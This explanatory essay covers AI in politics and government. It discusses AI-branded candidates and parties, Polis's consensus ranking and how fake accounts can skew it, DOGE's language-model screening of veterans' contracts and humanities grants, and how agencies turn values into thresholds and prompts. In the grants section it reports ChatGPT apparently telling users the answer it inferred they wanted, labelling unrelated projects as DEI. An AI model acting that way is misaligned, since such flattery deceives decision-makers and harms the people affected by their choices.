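Colombia allowed an AI's name on its ballots. On 8 March 2026, two people ran as "Gaitana IA" for the seats in Congress that Colombia reserves for Indigenous representatives. Carlos Redondo Rincón, a mechatronics engineer from the Senú people, would have sat in the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist, in the House of Representatives. They won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat, according to Latin America Reports' *‘Gaitana IA’* (2026). It is still unclear why the electoral registry accepted the name.

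Gaitana's co-founder, Natalia Aase, described it as a tool for reaching consensus and said that, unlike ChatGPT, it does not generate text. Members of a Senú community, aged 14 to 25, developed it from their custom of gathering around tables to discuss subjects such as fishing or women's health. Supporters would propose and debate ideas online, and the software would organise what they wrote. Once they had collectively agreed on a proposal, the two members of Congress would decide the direction of the resulting bill.

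At least 100 people would have to approve each decision. Aase argued that this protects against corruption, since somebody might manipulate one person but cannot manipulate a hundred "if you don't even know who they are". The argument has some merit, because strangers are hard to bribe. But anonymity also makes it hard to verify that the hundred are different people, or that they belong to the community the seat is for. Gaitana records its data on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to alter afterwards, which protects votes already cast but does not show who cast them.

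### A penguin as party leader

The Japanese party Path to Rebirth proposed giving AI a role inside the party, not in public office. All 42 of its candidates lost in the June 2025 Tokyo assembly election, and all ten lost in the Upper House election a month later, Tokyo Weekender reports. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, then resigned. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to replace him and announced in September that the new leader would be a chatbot in the form of a penguin, according to Lau and Asada's *AI have a dream?*.

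Okumura formally remained the leader because the law requires a party's official representative to be human, according to Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin*. The AI penguin would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among its members, but would not direct their political activities, TRT World reports. The party has no platform and lets members set their own agendas. Okumura had not yet worked out when or how to introduce the system.

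Software could reasonably share out a party's campaign money if the members agreed on a formula, but agreeing on one is the difficult part. Money could go to the candidates most likely to win, to those with the least money of their own, or to all candidates equally, and a party with no common policy has little to guide the choice.

### Listening to the public in Romania and Japan

Romania tried a similar technology inside government in March 2023, when it introduced Ion, "the world's first AI councilor", to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. Ion had no vote, and ministers could use or ignore its summaries as they liked. The prime minister demonstrated Ion in a live conversation, but Kayser-Bril writes that the conversation later turned out to have been staged and that Ion's website stopped responding in early 2025.

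Team Mirai uses AI for much the same purpose, but its politicians hold seats and can act on what they hear. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes. He founded the party in May 2025 and won a seat in the Upper House that July. Team Mirai uses an AI interviewer to gather voters' views, according to a favourable essay on Schneier on Security, *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026). Unlike a form, an interviewer can ask follow-up questions, such as whether somebody who complains about childcare is unhappy with the price, the hours or the distance. The party's politicians still decide what to propose and how to vote.

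In the Lower House election of 8 February 2026, Team Mirai won 3.97 million votes (6.9%) and 11 seats, according to Asia Times (2026). All 11 came from proportional representation, in which voters choose a party (Jiji Press, *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)*, 2026). That was no more than its share of the vote, since 6.9% of the 176 proportional seats would be about 12. The party may still have had some luck, because the governing Liberal Democratic Party won 14 more proportional seats than it had candidates to fill, and these went to other parties (Asia News Network, *Japan’s ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties*, 2026). Team Mirai has a voice but little power in the 465-seat chamber, where the governing party holds 316 seats.

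An August interview with Anno for HuffPost Korea, 조 (2026), in *[허프 인터뷰] 일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, still presented Team Mirai's 11 seats as the upset of the year. The seats are not clear evidence that voters want AI to gather their opinions, because the party also campaigned for self-driving buses and government chatbots, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), and some voters may simply have liked a young outsider.

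### How Polis ranks opinions

A party that collects thousands of comments needs some way to decide which ones matter most. Polis, an open-source program for large online consultations, is a useful example because its method is public and simple enough to check by hand. Andrew Gray, a lawyer who promised to use it to become a "superhuman Member of Parliament", got 99 votes in a by-election in northern England in 2023. The program works like this:

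1. Participants write short statements, such as "The council should close the high street to cars."
2. Other participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on each statement. They cannot reply to it.
3. The software compares everybody's votes and puts people who voted alike into the same group. It does not ask about age, party or income.
4. For each statement, it estimates the rate of agreement within each group.
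5. It multiplies these rates together and ranks the statements by the result.

The formula, with one term for each group, is:

score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The added 1 and 2 smooth the rates, which matters when few people have voted. If a single member of a group has voted on a statement and agreed, the plain rate is 100%, but the smoothed rate is 2/3. The adjustment has less effect as more votes come in. It also keeps any rate from being exactly zero, which would make the whole score zero.

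Suppose 400 people take part, and the software finds a group of 300 and a group of 100. Everybody votes on two statements. In the large group, 270 people agree with statement X and 180 with statement Y. In the small group, 10 agree with X and 60 with Y.

| | Large group (300) | Small group (100) | Share of all 400 | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 271/302 = 0.897 | 11/102 = 0.108 | **70%** | 0.10 |
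| Statement Y | 181/302 = 0.599 | 61/102 = 0.598 | 60% | **0.36** |

X wins by 280 supporters to 240 if each person counts equally. Y wins the Polis ranking by a wide margin because both groups moderately like it, while the small group overwhelmingly rejects X.

The multiplication reflects a value judgement that a proposal should have support in every group and that a group's size should not matter. One more supporter in the small group would raise X's score by about 9%, as much as about 25 more in the large group. Giving some citizens 25 times the influence of others would be indefensible in an election, but Polis is used to find proposals acceptable to people who usually disagree. A statement that 90% of one side likes and 90% of the other rejects is poorly suited to that purpose.

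The rule strongly protects a minority from proposals it dislikes but does little to help it get what it wants. Suppose the small group speaks another language and 90 of its members want schools that teach in it, but only 30 people in the large group agree. The proposal scores 31/302 × 91/102, or 0.09, about as low as X, and the small group's children are still taught in the majority's language. A ranking that rewards broad agreement will therefore tend to favour mild proposals, and sometimes the status quo, even when one group badly needs a change.

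The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it treated all 400 people as a single group, X would win by 0.70 to 0.60. The grouping depends on which statements people submit, so someone who floods the consultation with statements about one dispute can make the software group people by their views on it.

Fake accounts could do more damage. Suppose 400 real people form one group and 300 of them support a new tram line. Somebody adds 40 fake accounts that vote alike, and the software puts them in a group of their own. If all 40 reject the tram line, its score falls to 301/402 × 1/42, or 0.02, although it would still have 68% support in a simple count. Organisers can reduce this danger by checking identities, but then people may be less willing to say what they think.

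### Whether such a system represents voters better

One argument for these tools is that politicians currently hear the public badly. Members of parliament learn what people think from letters, meetings and lobbyists, and most constituents never contact them. A chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once, at any hour, and a language model can read every comment when a human assistant would read only a sample. Endacott acknowledged that he could not often be in Brighton, and hearing from residents through software would have been better than not hearing from them.

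A consultation can reach more people and still be unrepresentative. Suppose a town of 100,000 is considering a new road, which 40% of residents support and 60% oppose. If 4% of supporters but only 1% of opponents comment online, there will be 1,600 comments in favour and 600 against. The consultation will show 73% support for a road that most of the town opposes. Software that sorts the comments perfectly will still report the wrong majority, because the data leaves out the views of residents who did not comment. Polis has an advantage over a head count, because a side does not gain weight just by turning up in greater numbers, but people who do not take part cannot form a group.

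Taking opinions one issue at a time can also produce contradictory demands, even if everybody takes part. In a group of three voters, the first might want lower taxes and the same public services, and accept borrowing. The second might want lower taxes and no borrowing, and accept service cuts. The third might want the same services and no borrowing, and accept higher taxes. Lower taxes, unchanged services and no borrowing each have the support of two of the three voters, but no government can deliver all of them together. A delegate who follows the majority on every question will eventually face this problem, and somebody then has to choose which demand to drop. A party programme is partly a way of making that choice before the election, so that voters can judge the whole package.

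The election results do not test the claim. People can dislike an AI candidate whose software would have represented them well, and Endacott and Miller were also unknown independents, who rarely get many votes. A better test would put the same statements to a random sample of constituents and compare their answers with the system's summary. It would then check whether the system's recommendations or the sitting politician's record came closer to the sample's views on a list of real votes. None of these candidates appears to have done this. Team Mirai is the best placed to try because it has members in both chambers and a record of votes.

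## Language models used to cancel contracts and draft rules in Washington

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Donald Trump created to cut spending and Elon Musk initially ran, used large language models to choose Department of Veterans Affairs contracts and humanities grants to cancel. Formally, the models only gave advice. But an executive order that February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and officials on such a deadline have little time to question a model's list.

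### The script that marked contracts as "munchable"

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, began work for DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on 17 March 2025. By the next day he had a program for finding contracts that the VA could do without, which he had written partly with AI, ProPublica (2025) reports. It worked like this:

1. The program took the first 10,000 characters of a contract and discarded the rest.
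2. It asked an OpenAI model to extract details such as the supplier, the service and the total value.
3. It showed the model the same opening text again and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it.
4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees.

Ten thousand characters covers only the first few pages, which mostly contain summary information. OpenAI already sold models that could read more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was paying for.

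The prompt exempted direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and consultants whom VA staff could not replace. It classed as dispensable anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any service that employees could easily provide themselves. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which reprints ProPublica's analysis with the wording of the prompt, shows that it also listed call centres, recruitment, diversity and climate programmes, research data platforms, and support for initiatives "like PACT Act", a 2022 law that expanded care for veterans exposed to toxic substances.

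Some of the instructions conflicted. The prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but listed "healthcare technology management", the term hospitals use for maintaining medical equipment, as munchable. The prompt also exempted audits of medical billing, yet the model flagged a contract for accurate records and billing, which it called essential but a "soft service". The model flagged internet connections for VA offices as too far removed from patients. It also flagged more than 500 contracts because staff could supposedly do the work, while the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs. Lavingia accepted that some of these services were better left to contractors.

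The model could recommend cancellation even when it lacked information. In one case it marked every field "not found", then labeled the contract munchable because there was no evidence of clinical support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The prompt also included corrections for past mistakes, all of them instructions to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough".

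The model made worse errors with dollar values. It reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It had sometimes read an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked out an unrelated number. So many identical values should have raised suspicion. The correct figures were in a public database, so there was no need to use a language model to find them.

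### Which contracts the VA cancelled

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen that the script had flagged. Nobody outside the department therefore knows how many cancellations began with the model. The confirmed ones include contracts to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments, analyze blood samples for a research project, and provide tools to measure and improve nursing care.

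Lavingia said that mistakes were certainly made, but that VA staff had corrected the wrong values and no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He published the code so others could use and improve it. DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Its spokesman said that contracting experts and senior staff had examined each decision several times, and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. According to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, had told Congress that the VA typically cancelled contracts for work it could do itself. Whether the VA could do the work itself was also one of the two most important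 tests in Lavingia's prompt, though the VA may have arrived at it separately.

These assurances are hard to check. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. ProPublica also reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate in June 2025, complaining that the only list of cancelled contracts they had received was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

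### How a list can settle the outcome

The VA had 76,000 contracts to review in 30 days, or about 22 working days. If 100 people had worked on them for eight hours a day, they would have had 17,600 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes per contract. If they had reviewed only the 2,000 that the model flagged, they would have had almost nine hours for each.

The best argument for such a tool is that nobody can properly read 76,000 contracts in a month, and a rough first sort lets people concentrate on the likely savings. This works only if reviewers get the nine hours and use them to read the contracts. A reviewer with only a few minutes will read the model's summary instead. The summary of the ceiling-lift contract described it as administrative support, which would not prompt a reviewer to look further.

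Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract on DOGE's lists, and one internal email limited them to a single sentence of 255 characters. Under those conditions, a contract is canceled unless someone successfully defends it in time. A model that supplies the list has in effect moved beyond advising to the fifth step on the scale of formal authority, where a decision takes effect unless a human objects. It is unclear how far the VA used the same procedure for the model's list.

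The VA has a stronger case for speed in disability claims than in contract reviews, because delay harms veterans who are waiting for money, while it's not obvious that a slower contract review harms anyone. The VA receives more than two million claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. According to ProPublica, a senior official told DOGE in March 2025 that a small pilot had settled 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and that the VA aimed to reach 30% and then go higher, with the help of AI and other automation. At two million claims a year, that would raise the number of quick decisions from 60,000 to 600,000. The risk to veterans would depend largely on whether the software only approved clear claims or also refused some, because a veteran who is wrongly refused has to appeal.

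### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives and museums. Its chairperson awards grants, normally after hearing from a council of private citizens who know the field. Grant terminations had been so rare that an official with about 20 years at the agency could recall only a couple. In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The fullest account of how DOGE chose them is in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, by McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the lawsuits.

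NEH staff had already rated grants from Joe Biden's presidency by how closely they related to subjects the new administration opposed, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees in their twenties with no background in grant-making, wanted to find more such grants. Fox searched the grants' descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

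Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated as having nothing to do with DEI. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked whether it related "at all" to DEI, requesting a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

The phrase "at all" made the test very easy to meet, and ChatGPT judged that many projects met it. It answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they shed light on Jewish thought, and for one to digitise a medical library's flap books, because this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". For a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities, it summarised the project and added "#DEI". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answer its users wanted and gave it. This is plausible, since language models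 tend to agree with their users, but nobody appears to have tested it by asking the question neutrally.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, was not told that a chatbot had written the explanations. He asked Fox to spare the grants that the spreadsheet listed as having no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the termination notices from an outside email address, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 Biden-era grants were kept.

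*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the case, concludes that DOGE "rubber-stamped" the chatbot's answers. This slightly overstates ChatGPT's role. The final list also drew on ratings by NEH staff, and McDonald's failed request suggests that a "no" from ChatGPT did not protect a grant. Fox and Cavanaugh seem to have wanted to cancel nearly all the grants and used the chatbot to produce reasons. At the VA, by contrast, the model's output determined which contracts went to the top of the list.

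### What the court held

In May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees. She found that the terminations violated the First Amendment because they punished viewpoints, and violated the right to equal protection because they singled out grants by characteristics such as race and sex. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments* quotes the declaration that DOGE lacked the power even to "identify, select, or direct" terminations.

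The government had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. According to SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*, McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it" and held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE was responsible for the answers because it had chosen the tool and written the question.

Using a chatbot made the case easier to prove. Officials seldom write down that they are cancelling something because it concerns black people, but the spreadsheet contained reasons of that kind for grant after grant. Ascher calls this a "smoking gun". The federal appeals court in New York is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

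### Repealing and drafting regulations

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had also built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to search about 200,000 federal regulations for rules that no statute required, and expected to eliminate around half of the 200,000. According to a DOGE presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. One team reviewing these one at a time during office hours would have spent less than five minutes on each. A housing department employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places. The White House replied that it had not approved any single plan.

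The tool's test is also too narrow, because a correct finding that no statute requires a rule is not a reason to repeal it. Congress often allows agencies to make rules without requiring them to, and such a rule, for example one on fire exits in public housing, may still be worth keeping.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that Transportation Department officials planned to have Google's Gemini write the first drafts of new regulations. Staff heard that Gemini could produce a draft in about 20 minutes, and the department had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a rule only had to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good. The United Arab Emirates also promises faster law-making using AI, but American agencies have to defend their rules in court.

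Drafting a rule often takes months or years, and much of the text is routine background that a model can write well. Today's models would also make fewer mistakes than the one Lavingia used. But the slow part of writing a good safety rule is usually finding out what causes accidents and what it would cost to prevent them, and when a draft reads fluently, it can be hard to notice that nobody has done this work.

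### Reasons, a record and a decision that is not arbitrary

No general rule of American administrative law forbids an agency to use a language model. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", whether a person or a model drafted it. The Supreme Court's leading decision on this standard, from 1983, requires an agency to examine the relevant data, give a satisfactory explanation for its choice and not ignore an important aspect of the problem. That case concerned the repeal of a car safety standard, so the test applies to deregulation too. Before making or repealing most rules, an agency must also publish its proposal and respond to significant public comments.

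An agency's explanation must also give its real reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. An agency can adopt a model's reasoning if an official has checked it and agrees, but a decision is legally vulnerable if the agency made it first and then asked a chatbot to justify it. The NEH's notices had a further problem, because they told grantees that the agency was redirecting its funds and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

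A court can test an agency's explanation only if it has the material the agency considered. The government at first gave Judge McMahon 27 documents as its complete record on the grants, and none showed that a chatbot had been used. In December 2025 she ordered the government to supply the rest, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. The record must contain everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". That would ordinarily include a model's prompts and outputs, so an agency that deletes them may be unable to defend its decision.

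McMahon did not decide whether the grant terminations were arbitrary under the Act. The plaintiffs had already won on other grounds, and recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court have made it doubtful that ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about grants. Contract terminations are even harder to challenge. The government can usually end a contract for its own convenience if it pays for the work done, and a contractor's claim for money generally goes to a specialised court. The munchable script would probably fail the 1983 test because it ignored most of each contract's text, but the patients and researchers who lost a service would struggle to get a court to apply that test.

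Ascher suggests that officials use a language model only where they can meaningfully check its work, which could include summarising research or looking for weaknesses in a draft. This is a good rule, although it removes much of the promised speed. Officials can check in seconds whether a model has quoted a contract's value correctly, but they have to ask the hospital to check a claim that it can manage without the contract.

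## Turning public values into instructions for a machine

Laws and political promises rarely contain everything a program needs. A parliament can tell an agency to stop fraud or to help disabled people live at home, but somebody has to write the exact test that the software applies to each case. This work, called value specification, turns a public aim into the rule, target or prompt that a system follows. Every system described so far needed some of it.

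| Case | Question left open | How someone settled it, or would |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Which income mismatches to pursue, and who should check them | The department pursued them all and left the checking to recipients |
| Arkansas home care | How many hours of help each degree of disability calls for | The department fixed weekly hours for 23 groups |
| Michigan unemployment claims | What shows that a claimant meant to deceive | The agency accepted certain questionnaire answers, or no answer |
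| Amsterdam's fraud model | What makes an application suspicious | City staff used the conclusions of past investigations |
| Albanian tenders | How far better quality justifies a higher price | Officials would choose the weights |
| Emirati cabinet adviser | Which evidence should reach ministers | Officials approve the system's sources |
| Kazakhstan's state fund | What a good board decision looks like | The fund supplied its rules and the board's past decisions |
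| Polis consultations | Whether a larger group should count for more | The designers gave every group equal weight |
| Veterans' contracts | Which services veterans can do without | One engineer wrote a definition into a prompt |

Robodebt's officials also replaced a test that the law had already set, whereas somebody had to make most of the choices in the table because the law left them open.

### From a target to something a computer can count

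An agency first chooses a target, the thing it wants to find or improve. A child protection office wants to find children at risk of abuse, and a health programme wants to find the patients who most need extra care. No database records either directly, so developers choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the target.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the proxies that eight American tools use. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to detect child maltreatment, but it predicts whether, within two years, a child will enter foster care or the family will be reported several more times. ImpactPro, which selects patients for a health programme, uses the cost of their care as a proxy for how ill they are.

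Foster care placements and medical costs are proxies that partly measure how institutions behave. Officials help decide which children enter foster care, so a model that predicts placement will reproduce any bias they have against poor families. Patients who struggle to get an appointment cost less than equally ill patients who see a doctor often, so a model that predicts costs will underestimate their needs. More data of the same kind would not correct either error.

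*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that agencies answer a written set of questions about such problems before they build anything. A useful question to include would be whether the agency would be satisfied if only the proxy improved. For example, a health programme could cut costs by discouraging patients from seeing a doctor, but the people running it would not consider that a success.

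### The price of each kind of error

The agency must also decide how sure it has to be before it acts. Let q be the estimated probability that an application is fraudulent. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here an investigation of an innocent person, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, a fraud that the agency misses. Investigating has an expected error cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the person is innocent. Leaving the application alone has an expected error cost of q × C_FN. Investigating is therefore the cheaper choice when (1 − q) × C_FP is less than q × C_FN, which rearranges to:

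q > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) derives a more general version. Once an agency has chosen how to score right and wrong decisions, the best decision about people with identical data depends only on those scores and on how often the outcome occurs among those people.

Suppose a missed fraud costs €2,000 and a wrongful investigation costs €500, mostly in staff time. The threshold for investigating is then a 20% probability of fraud (500/2,500). If the agency also counts the harm to the innocent person, such as late payments, unpaid rent and a stranger searching their home, and puts the total cost of a wrongful investigation at €4,500, the threshold rises to 69% (4,500/6,500).

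Suppose a model reviews 1,000 applications and correctly estimates a 5% chance of fraud for 700 of them, 30% for 200 and 80% for 100.

| | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Applications investigated | 300 | 100 |
| Frauds found | 140 | 80 |
| Frauds missed | 35 | 95 |
| Innocent people investigated | 160 | 20 |
| Cost of errors, at €500 per wrongful investigation | **€150,000** | €200,000 |
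| Cost of errors, at €4,500 per wrongful investigation | €790,000 | **€280,000** |

The model is equally accurate in both columns. The number of innocent people investigated is either 160 or 20, depending on how much weight is given to the trouble an investigation causes them.

Any threshold for investigating applications implies a judgment about how bad a needless investigation is compared with a missed case, even if nobody made that judgment deliberately. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56. If its scores were true probabilities, this implied that a needless investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case (0.56/0.44). But the training data contained too many investigation-worthy cases. Suppose they made up half of the training data and 7% of real applications, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then mean a real probability of about 9%. The same threshold would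 imply that a missed case was ten times as bad as a needless investigation, so the city's choice of training cases would have changed its policy.

Developers often decide how to weigh false positives against false negatives, although they have no authority to do so. Wang and colleagues note that for most uses there is no consensus on how to weigh these errors, and that agencies buying such systems often don't notice they are delegating policy to the developer. The head of an agency has a better claim to decide but also has a conflict of interest, because the agency's budget reflects missed frauds but not the distress of innocent people. Under Robodebt, false positives brought in money, which the government later had to return.

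Legislatures and courts already decide publicly how to weigh one kind of error against another, through standards of proof. The usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", is a threshold of 50% and treats both errors as equally bad. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. A parliament could set the minimum probability that justifies a home visit without putting a figure in euros on the visit, or it could make the agency publish its threshold and defend the trade-off between errors that it implies.

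### Who counts, and when to make an exception

The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them, so somebody must decide whose costs to include. The veterans' contracts prompt gave little weight to future patients by treating research platforms as dispensable, and Amsterdam had to choose which measure of fairness to satisfy. The results also depend on whose records are available. According to Wang and colleagues, the Allegheny tool's data cover people who use public services, including publicly funded therapy, but leave out families who pay for the same help privately, so a wealthy family with the same troubles can have a shorter file.

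Instructions may also leave out facts that nobody foresaw. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work Recht discusses, imagined a table that gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. If Glotz has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows that should ignore the table. But officials who are allowed to ignore it whenever they feel sure will sometimes be wrong, and they may make exceptions mostly for people they like. Meehl proposed recording the exceptions and checking whether they turned out better than the table's predictions.

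Some agencies might ration exceptions instead. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models a caseworker who may override the default policy a limited number of times. The best strategy is to use an override only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold that changes with circumstances. The study found that, in practice, override rates peak on Mondays and early in the financial year. Unless the most deserving cases arrive then, someone whose file comes up on a Friday has a worse chance of an exception.

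### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues doubt that better choices of this kind can rescue a large class of systems. They call the practice "predictive optimization": using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and deciding what happens to that person accordingly. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples and studied eight closely. They concluded that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how theirs avoids seven common flaws. Two of these are poor proxies and unequal errors between groups. The other five are:

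1. **A good prediction can lead to a bad decision.** A student who will leave college because of a move to another city gains nothing from extra tuition. Setting higher bail for people who seem likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so.
2. **The training data may not match the people the tool judges.** American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to detain before trial. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so courts detain too many people.
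3. **Lives are hard to predict.** A simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
4. **Proper appeals are expensive.** Explaining a complex model and reviewing its mistakes uses up much of the staff time it was meant to save.
5. **People adapt.** One plan would have allocated kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance, which gave them less reason to look after their kidneys.

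This argument does not cover Robodebt or the Arkansas algorithm, which applied rules that people had written. Amsterdam's model is a borderline case because it learned from officials' past conclusions rather than from a later event.

The main reply is that officials also predict what people will do, and usually do it worse. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no facts and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime after release. Recht cites two reviews of later studies that compared formulas with experts:

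| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Recht accepts this evidence but calls the contest "a rigged game". The studies cover questions with a few possible answers and compare the average success of experts and formulas using the same data. Under those conditions, a good statistical rule wins almost by definition. The studies do not test whether the agency asked the right question. Recht adds that formulas lose accuracy as the population changes, and that experts who defer to them for long enough may lose their skill.

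This reply answers some of the objections better than others. If lives are hard to predict, they are hard for caseworkers to predict too, so that objection is a poor reason to go back to unaided judgement. The reply does not answer the objection about proxies, because a formula can beat every expert at predicting foster placements and still be bad at finding abused children. The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Burgess's method was simple addition, and Wang and colleagues cite research showing that formulas that can be worked out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. A published points table would be a better default for most agencies than a complex model, because claimants could check their own scores.

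Wang and colleagues would often avoid individual predictions. An agency could instead hold a lottery among everyone who qualifies, or use broad published categories such as age and income. Supporters of prediction answer that categories are crude and that well-organised groups lobby to be included. But *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals beats targeting whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only if the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. Where poverty is concentrated in a few districts and money is short, an agency may do better to help everyone in those districts without scoring individuals.

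Another argument for algorithms is consistency. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were somewhat influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the model followed precedent. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply. AI models made no mistakes and always applied the rules the same way, whereas judges reached varying results. Posner suspects this rigidity may be a weakness. He compared the models to law students, who are also rigid, and asked whether people would want law students as judges.

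For a routine benefit claim, most people would probably accept some rigidity in exchange for equal treatment, but models do not always treat claimants equally. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared models with human experts on disability assessments. Neither group's assessments of how well a person could function were significantly linked to whether it granted the finding that leads to benefits.

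### Statutes, training data and prompts

A government can put its values into a statute, into the cases it uses to train a model, or into a prompt.

| | Statute | Training data | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it leaves open | Vague words and unforeseen cases | Why officials decided as they did | How the model interprets each word |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Experts, mostly by testing the model | Anyone, if the agency publishes it |
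| Who can change it | The legislature | Whoever selects the cases | Whoever can edit the system's settings |
| How long a change takes | Months or years | Usually weeks or months | Minutes |

Lawmakers sometimes leave a word vague on purpose. Parties that disagree about what "hardship" means can still pass a law that uses the word, and officials, claimants and courts then argue over its meaning. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn that a language model will pick one meaning without revealing that there were others, which moves the power to interpret from accountable bodies to the model's designers. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. A librarian would also have had to choose a meaning, but parents could have asked the librarian to defend it.

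Prompts have one great advantage over training data because people can read them. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) calls prompts a "configurable policy layer" and describes how control over it is split. The provider controls the model, a contractor often writes the prompt, and the public body receives the results with no record of how they were produced.

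Mushkani also ran a small trial in which a model judged 50 disputes over street space, such as whether to use it for parking or a cycle lane. The model recommended a compromise in 24% of cases when a single author wrote the prompt, and in about half when community groups wrote the prompts. Twelve raters from those communities found the results more acceptable when the groups could also veto prompts. The trial is too small to show that community prompts are better, and a compromise is not always the best use of a street, but it shows how much a model's recommendations can depend on who writes the prompt.

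Even a published prompt does not fully determine the policy, because small changes in wording can alter the result. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satnav is a car "accessory", and phrased each question in nine ways. Changes as slight as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" could change the ruling.

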